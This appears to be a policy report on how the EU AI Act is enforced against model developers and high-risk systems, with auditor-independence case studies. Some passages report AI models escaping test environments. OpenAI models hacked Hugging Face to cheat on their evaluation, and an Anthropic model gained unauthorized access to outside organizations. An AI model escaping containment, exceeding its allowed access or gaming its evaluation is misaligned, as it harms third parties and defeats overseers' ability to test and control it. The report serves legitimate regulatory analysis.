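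The Act does not require model developers to hire an outside auditor, a requirement Illinois will impose from 2028. All developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. A developer can do nearly all of this in-house, so an independent check happens only if the company arranges one or the Commission steps in.

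### Information requests and model evaluations

The Commission's first power is to request information under Article 91 of the Act. It can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that ignores the request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined for that alone.

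If the documents don't show whether the company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this after its scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk. Before demanding access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company describes its internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can request to evaluate a company's AI model. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's source code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behavior. It can also ask to use the company's servers and to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The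 Commission's access can be as broad as that of the company's employees. The company must meet the deadline in the Commission's decision and can't impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions as they came in and adjust the model to pass.

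The Commission may have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. The company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but nobody has to act on the objection, and the Commission may dismiss the expert over it only if the company's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing. The regulation also doesn't give the company a right to redact what the experts tell the Commission, whereas Anthropic can redact METR's reports.

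The rules on independence could make experts hard to find. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with the company being evaluated, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have current arrangements with OpenAI. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. But few organizations know how to test the most advanced models, and most of these organizations learned by working with the companies that make the models.

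### Ordering changes and halting a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them legally binding and declares that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or if the decision to close it relied on misleading information.

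In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without first opening a formal case. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of a violation, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the EU regulation sets no maximum length for such measures.

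Interim measures still depend on finding a violation. If a company has followed every rule but its model turns out to be dangerous, interim measures are hard to justify, and the Commission would have to use its ordinary power to order the company to reduce a serious systemic risk.

### How the Commission imposes a fine

The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller developers can be fined a larger share of their sales. For a startup with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is 30% of a year's sales.

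The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these cases, but the Act as adopted has only one. With a lower maximum for refusals, a company with something to hide would risk a smaller fine by refusing an evaluation than by failing it.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in at most 50 pages plus evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file if they keep it confidential. The Commission then closes the case or adopts a decision. Article 101 of the Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase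 them.

The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, even a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A company therefore gains little by stalling.

Two weaknesses of Europe's data protection fines are less of a problem under the AI Act. A model developer can't escape its regulator by opening an office in another country, as OpenAI in effect did with Italy's data protection authority, because only the Commission enforces the Act against model developers. And an appeal suspends a Commission decision only if the court orders a suspension, whereas in Ireland an appeal automatically delays payment of a data protection fine.

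### What is signing the code of practice worth?

The Act sets broad duties. For example, it requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests are enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

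A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but this gives it less protection than following a harmonized standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally adopted for the purpose. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies until somebody shows otherwise. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create this presumption. A company that keeps every promise in the code has a good defense, but the Commission can still find a violation.

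A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties and must show that it meets them in some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information. So the code relies partly on a modest reward for cooperation. A company with a large legal department might prefer answering extra questions to making specific promises about how it tests its models.

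Signing also creates a risk for the company. If it promises to run a particular test and then skips it, investigators can compare its records with the written promise. Meta has made no such promise, so investigators would first have to establish what counts as an adequate alternative.

### High-risk systems and the CE mark

Tamarind, the fictional maker of hiring software, would be on the national track, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, Tamarind will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and have procedures to find and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. Before the software goes on sale, Tamarind will check it against these requirements itself, with no outside review required, then sign a declaration that it conforms and attach the CE mark.

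For most high-risk software, the mark is only the company's own statement, though a buyer who sees it might assume that an inspector approved the product. The Act sets no minimum ratio between the pass rates of women and men. Whether Tamarind's ratio of 0.6 violated the Act would probably depend on how seriously the company had looked for the cause and what it had done about it.

Notified bodies, the outside assessors that member states designate, assess two kinds of AI system. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, although a provider that fully follows harmonized standards can choose to assess itself. The second is AI that performs a safety function in a product that needs outside assessment under existing safety law, as many medical devices do. If that law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonized standards instead of an outside assessor, the AI Act keeps that option.

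If a notified body has certified an AI system, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time. It has more power than the private certifiers behind ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider that needs a notified body's certificate can't legally sell the system without it. However, notified bodies for other products have sometimes missed serious faults.

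Once a product is on sale, the national market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. It can also order the company to correct the fault, withdraw the product or recall it. This would be the first point at which the Act guarantees that anyone outside Tamarind can check its product. The authority would do so only if a complaint, an incident or an inspection program brought the company to its attention.

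The amended Act moves supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on GPT-5, while a national authority would still supervise one that Tamarind built on the same model. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, where officials are to start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

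### Fines for high-risk systems

Article 99 of the Act sets three ceilings for AI systems, and each member state writes its own penalty rules within them.

| Violation | Maximum for a large company |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
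| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. If Tamarind had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules and €200,000 for misleading an authority.

The maximum fine for giving misleading information is low enough that lying could be worthwhile. Suppose an authority asks Tamarind for its bias figures, and an honest answer would certainly bring the full €600,000 fine. If Tamarind sends a false figure instead, it pays €800,000 for both violations if the authority finds out and nothing if it doesn't. Counting only the fines, lying costs Tamarind less on average if the chance of being caught is below 75%. An authority could reduce the temptation by giving smaller fines to companies that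 cooperate.

### Two delays

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The powers over general-purpose models started on time, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

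The European Parliament and Council say the rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were late. Member states had until August 2, 2025, to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. A country could have an authority without appearing on the list, and member states compared early experience with market surveillance at a meeting in November, so some have started work. But if the rules had applied in August, companies in many countries would have had little reason to worry about an inspection.

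The delay disadvantages people who apply for jobs or loans, because they must rely on discrimination and data protection law for 16 more months. It also does nothing to make governments hurry, since it gave more time to the countries that missed the deadline.

A grace period extends the delay for some products. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Tamarind could release its software in November 2027 and sell that version for years. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but Tamarind would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

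Notified bodies that already assess products under other safety laws may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products begin, so bodies that want to continue will need a separate designation under the AI Act.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its new powers just after an incident that seemed like a good test of them. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, the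 Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were far from simple. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

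*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published a summary of their training data. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on somebody else's model, which could bring it evidence that a developer wouldn't volunteer.

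In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

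In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. There appears to be no public report of the Commission demanding access to a model, ordering a company to change one or imposing a fine under the Act.

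### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. The answer also matters for Google, which reported a similar escape in September.

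The exemption is sensible because developers need to be able to test dangerous abilities in a laboratory without first meeting the rules for a finished product. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it covers accidents during such tests.

But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission might add that a company that can't contain a model during a test has probably also misjudged the risks of the models it already sells, which the Act clearly covers. This is the stronger argument if the Commission finds the same weakness in how the company handles its released models. Otherwise, a court might overturn a fine for the escape alone. An exemption that broad would leave a serious gap, because a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it.

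### Dialogue or penalties?

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The dialogues are the bottom level of the enforcement pyramid, and they suit rules that nobody has applied before. A developer can discuss a weakness more openly if it doesn't expect a fine to follow, and officials learn how companies test their models.

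Critics worry that the AI Office will never move to stronger measures. In July, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". An open letter in November asked for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

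The Commission's record so far is better than critics feared, but it doesn't yet resolve their concerns. The Commission took three weeks to send its first requests, and it followed up when the answers about the summer's incidents were inadequate. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its case against X within months of the rules taking effect, and Christoph argues that platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw this. But it took two more years to fine X. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, after the company had replaced the models in question several times.

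A regulator that rushes to impose a fine may lose it, as Luxembourg lost its fine against Amazon because it had skipped required steps. The Commission can act faster without that risk by demanding access to a model, which doesn't require a finding of guilt. Evaluating the model would also let the Commission check whether the companies' written answers are accurate, which it can't do by asking more questions.

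A lack of staff may limit the Commission more than caution does. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety. Those 72 people have to supervise more than 30 developers, as well as the many AI systems that the amended Act assigns to the office. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Touzet proposes concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, but less so for copyright, which a small developer can infringe as much as a large one.

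The EU also faces pressure from industry and the US government. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry group, asked for "significant improvements" to the draft rules on model access and fines. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same reaction.

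### How large is 3%?

These fines are easiest to judge against a company's revenue. The table shows the maximum fine under each law for a hypothetical AI company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $5.7 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum | Share of yearly revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law, one tool for a full year | $547,500 | 0.001% | 6 minutes |
| Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
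| FRONTIER Act (proposed), a year without the required audit | $365 million | 0.7% | Under 3 days |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| GDPR | $2 billion | 4% | 15 days |
| Digital Services Act | $3 billion | 6% | 22 days |

Illinois would have to prove 500 repeat violations to reach the maximum fine the Commission can impose in one decision. The EU maximum also rises with the company's revenue. If revenue doubled to $100 billion, the EU maximum would rise to $3 billion, while the Illinois maximum would stay at $3 million per repeat violation unless legislators changed it.

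But $1.5 billion is only the maximum fine. Suppose the Commission has a 50% chance of discovering a violation and a 20% chance of then imposing a fine, and fixing the company's safety testing would cost $200 million. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $150 million, so the company would save money by not fixing it. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be $15 million, and even a company certain to be fined would pay $150 million, less than the cost of the fix.

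The high maximum fine still lets the Commission deter expensive violations if it has the staff and the will. Illinois can't deter such violations with fines alone.

Losing access to the European market could cost the company more than any fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a three-month ban on all its models would cost it $2.5 billion in sales. A 2% chance of such a ban would add $50 million to what it expects to lose, more than three times the $15 million from a typical fine. The ban could therefore be the stronger threat, if companies believe the Commission would cut European businesses off from models they use every day.

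## Who holds the auditors to account?

A regulator can fine a company or ban its product only after somebody has found a fault, and the company often hires the auditor who looks for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms. This auditee-pays model rewards lenient auditors, a problem that regulators in other industries have spent decades trying to fix.

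### Why lenient auditors win clients

Suppose Tamarind's auditor earns $40,000 a year in profit from the account and expects to keep it for five years. If it reports that the software passes women at 0.6 times the rate of men, Tamarind may hire somebody else, which would cost the auditor $200,000. Suppose also that the auditor's business is worth $3 million and would collapse if anyone exposed a false report. Counting only the money, a false report pays if the chance of exposure is below about 6.7%.

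An auditor can be lenient without lying, by testing a smaller sample or leaving a difficult product out of the scope. It can also accept the client's own definition of a vague rule, as EY did when it audited Facebook. Strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, so audits can become more lenient on average even if no auditor changes its behavior.

In theory, the risk to its reputation stops an auditor from going easy on a client. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that a firm with many clients should not risk losing them all to please one. But outsiders often can't tell a bad audit from a good one, and a single client may pay a large share of the firm's fees. A new AI audit firm has little reputation to lose, while an established accounting firm may want to sell consulting to the company it audits.

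Lenient auditing weakens a trust mark by letting careless companies earn and keep it, as they did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. It also weakens a fine by lowering q, the chance that an audit exposes a fault. In the earlier example of a $3 million fine, an auditor who cut that chance from 60% to 12% would reduce the expected penalty from $900,000 to $180,000.

Nobody appears to have counted how many published AI audits are independent. The closest evidence from 2026 is *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which found that nearly 75% of the 58 documents it reviewed used internal auditing and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Those documents were research papers, collected in late 2024, about how the parts of AI systems work together, so the figures are weak evidence about the audits that companies buy.

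### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on fixing the auditee-pays model comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

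The scheme required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

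Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
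- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were over the legal limit, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

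The table covers all the pollutants and follows from the study's estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as over the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors exposed about 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. With a $3 million fine and a 50% chance that the regulator acts, that increase in q in the expected-penalty formula would raise the expected penalty from about $0.5 million to $1.3 million.

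Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

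The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed behavior where plants expected severe penalties from the regulator. It seldom shut down a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power.

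The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Finally, the experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

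The new rules also didn't lead more plants to submit an audit. About 30% of plants in each group submitted none in the first year.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### What could AI regulators copy?

The Gujarat reforms would suit bias audits of hiring tools better than safety audits of the most advanced models.

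| Part of the reform | Bias audits of hiring tools | Safety audits of leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Workable if enough auditors qualify | Difficult, because few organizations qualify and several already work with the developers |
| Payment from a central pool | A fee on every covered employer or vendor | A levy on a handful of very large companies |
| Surprise repeat checks | A second auditor recalculates the ratios from the original data | A second team reruns some of the tests on a stored copy of the model |
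| Bonus for accuracy | Workable, because two auditors should get the same ratio | Risky, because the main conclusions are matters of judgment |

Repeat checks are probably the easiest part to adopt, since they don't require a regulator to take over hiring auditors. If a city rechecked one bias audit in five and always disqualified an auditor who had falsified one, the chance of exposure would be 20%, three times the 6.7% at which lying stops being profitable in Tamarind's case. The company would have to keep the audited version of its tool and the data, because an updated tool could give different results even if the first auditor was honest.

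One-year assignments would waste effort at a large AI developer, where an auditor may need months to understand the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. A regulator could choose the auditor for a fixed three-year term and bar the company from ending it early.

Many auditors will use AI to do some of the checking, which creates a different problem of independence. If the auditor's AI and the company's AI are built on the same model, they may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions a group of checkers provides:

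independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of checkers and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. In an earlier study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent opinions, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. A regulator that rechecks audits with AI should therefore use a different model from the first auditor's, and have people repeat some of the work.

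### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades and passed off cheap industrial silicone as medical gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as the notified body to assess its implants for the CE mark. PIP shut in 2010 after investigators uncovered the fraud. It went bankrupt and couldn't pay damages, so its victims sued the certifier, according to AP.

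TÜV Rheinland's main defense was that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but that they did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet legal requirements. Whether victims could claim damages depended on each country's law.

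National courts then disagreed. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV Rheinland, holding that it could rely on the documents PIP gave it. In France, a court found the certifier liable in 2013 and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court threw out the appeals court's decision in 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

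In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the certifier TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, a total of at least €39 million. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court reasoned that the certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorized supplier to fill the implants it was making. An appeals court in Paris also found the firm negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women (The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants*).

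TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that French appeal courts reached very different results in 2021. In two 2024 decisions, France's highest court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

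To make the comparison that the court in Aix-en-Provence expected, TÜV Rheinland needed only purchase and production records. AI auditors could make similar comparisons. If Tamarind billed its customers for screening 500,000 applicants but gave the auditor data on only 300,000, the auditor should ask about the other 200,000. An auditor of a leading developer could compare the computing power the developer bought with the training runs it disclosed.

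The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits. This was a more useful response than the lawsuits, because such a visit could have exposed PIP while it was still selling implants. The lawsuits took more than a decade, and a victim's chance of compensation depended on the country where she sued.

### Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001. In the previous year, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. When the authorities began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents.

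A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had almost no business left. The firm as a whole had far more to lose than any one client could pay, but the partners who handled Enron's account had good reason to keep Enron happy.

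Andersen's collapse also left large companies with only four big audit firms to choose from. Regulators may hesitate to destroy another when so few remain, and they would face the same problem with AI auditors, because few organizations can test advanced AI. They need penalties short of closing a firm, such as fines, a ban on new clients or the removal of one person.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. But the audited company still pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, supported requiring companies to change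 auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the act.

There is reasonably good evidence that the inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors that were open to inspection with auditors that were not. In his 2016 study of foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began.

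Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings reports once their auditors came under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. Neither study directly measures how much fraud auditors missed.

The system still has serious weaknesses. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although these rates may not be typical of all audits because the inspectors choose many risky ones. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million because staff had used leaked lists of upcoming PCAOB inspections to alter past audit work. Inspectors of AI audits should therefore keep secret which audits they plan to inspect and take a copy of each auditor's records as soon as the audit ends.

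### Rules for AI certifiers and notified bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including rules on impartiality, for the private bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that breaks these requirements. But the client chooses and pays the certifier, and a certifier without accreditation can usually keep selling certificates to customers who don't check for accreditation.

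The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for notified bodies. Langenbucher explains that they must be independent of the companies they assess, have competent staff and take no direct part in designing the systems. A public authority checks that they qualify and can later restrict, suspend or withdraw their designation. Notified bodies can also face the fines that the Act sets for breaking most of its duties, even if no victim sues.

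The provider usually still chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities put into use, however, the market surveillance authority must do the assessment itself. The law also required the notified body for PIP's implants to be independent, so the EU's rules will work only if national authorities closely check how these bodies carry out assessments.

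### California's register of AI auditors

California's AB 1405, enacted on September 9, 2026, regulates AI auditors directly and applies to the same audits of internal controls as SB 813. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering.

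To register, auditors must list their certifications, describe their services and name the standards they use. They don't have to pass an exam, and the register must include a statement that a listing isn't a state endorsement.

The law deals with conflicts of interest in several ways:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
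- It can't audit a system or process that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign somebody who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

The rule on jobs is weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, a lead auditor can apply for a job at the company days after signing a favorable report. The prospect of that job can influence the report even if the auditor and the company have never discussed it.

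Under AB 1405, each audit report must describe what the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This could discourage companies from restricting an audit and then advertising it as complete. But the report goes to the company, and the legislation doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from many of the requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

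The law sets no fines of its own and doesn't provide for routine inspections. Enforcement will depend on complaints, an approach that worked badly for New York City's hiring law. The audited company is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, and the public may never see the report. Employees of the audit firm are the most likely to know about misconduct, so the ban on retaliating against those who report it may be one of the law's most useful provisions.

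California could strengthen the register without a new law, because AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards for auditors. The agency could, for example, bring back the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a client. Regular repeat checks would need money, and the registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

### Should victims be able to sue the auditor?

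The threat of a lawsuit can deter an auditor from filing a false report even if its regulator does nothing. Tamarind's auditor stood to lose $200,000 by reporting honestly. If a false report carried a 5% chance of a $5 million judgment, it would cost the auditor $250,000 on average. But if the auditor were worth only $3 million and had no insurance, it could pay no more than that, and the average cost would fall to $150,000.

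Some legal scholars want auditors and other financial gatekeepers to pay for harm, up to a cap, whether or not they were careless. Langenbucher argues that this strict liability would be a mistake for AI auditors. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts, while experts still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" require. An AI auditor couldn't predict which judgments a court would later reject, and insurers would struggle to price coverage. Auditors might respond by demanding expensive precautions that do little good.

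These are good reasons to reject strict liability, but they don't justify protecting a careless auditor. A court can decide whether an auditor ignored an obvious discrepancy in the records without settling what fairness means.

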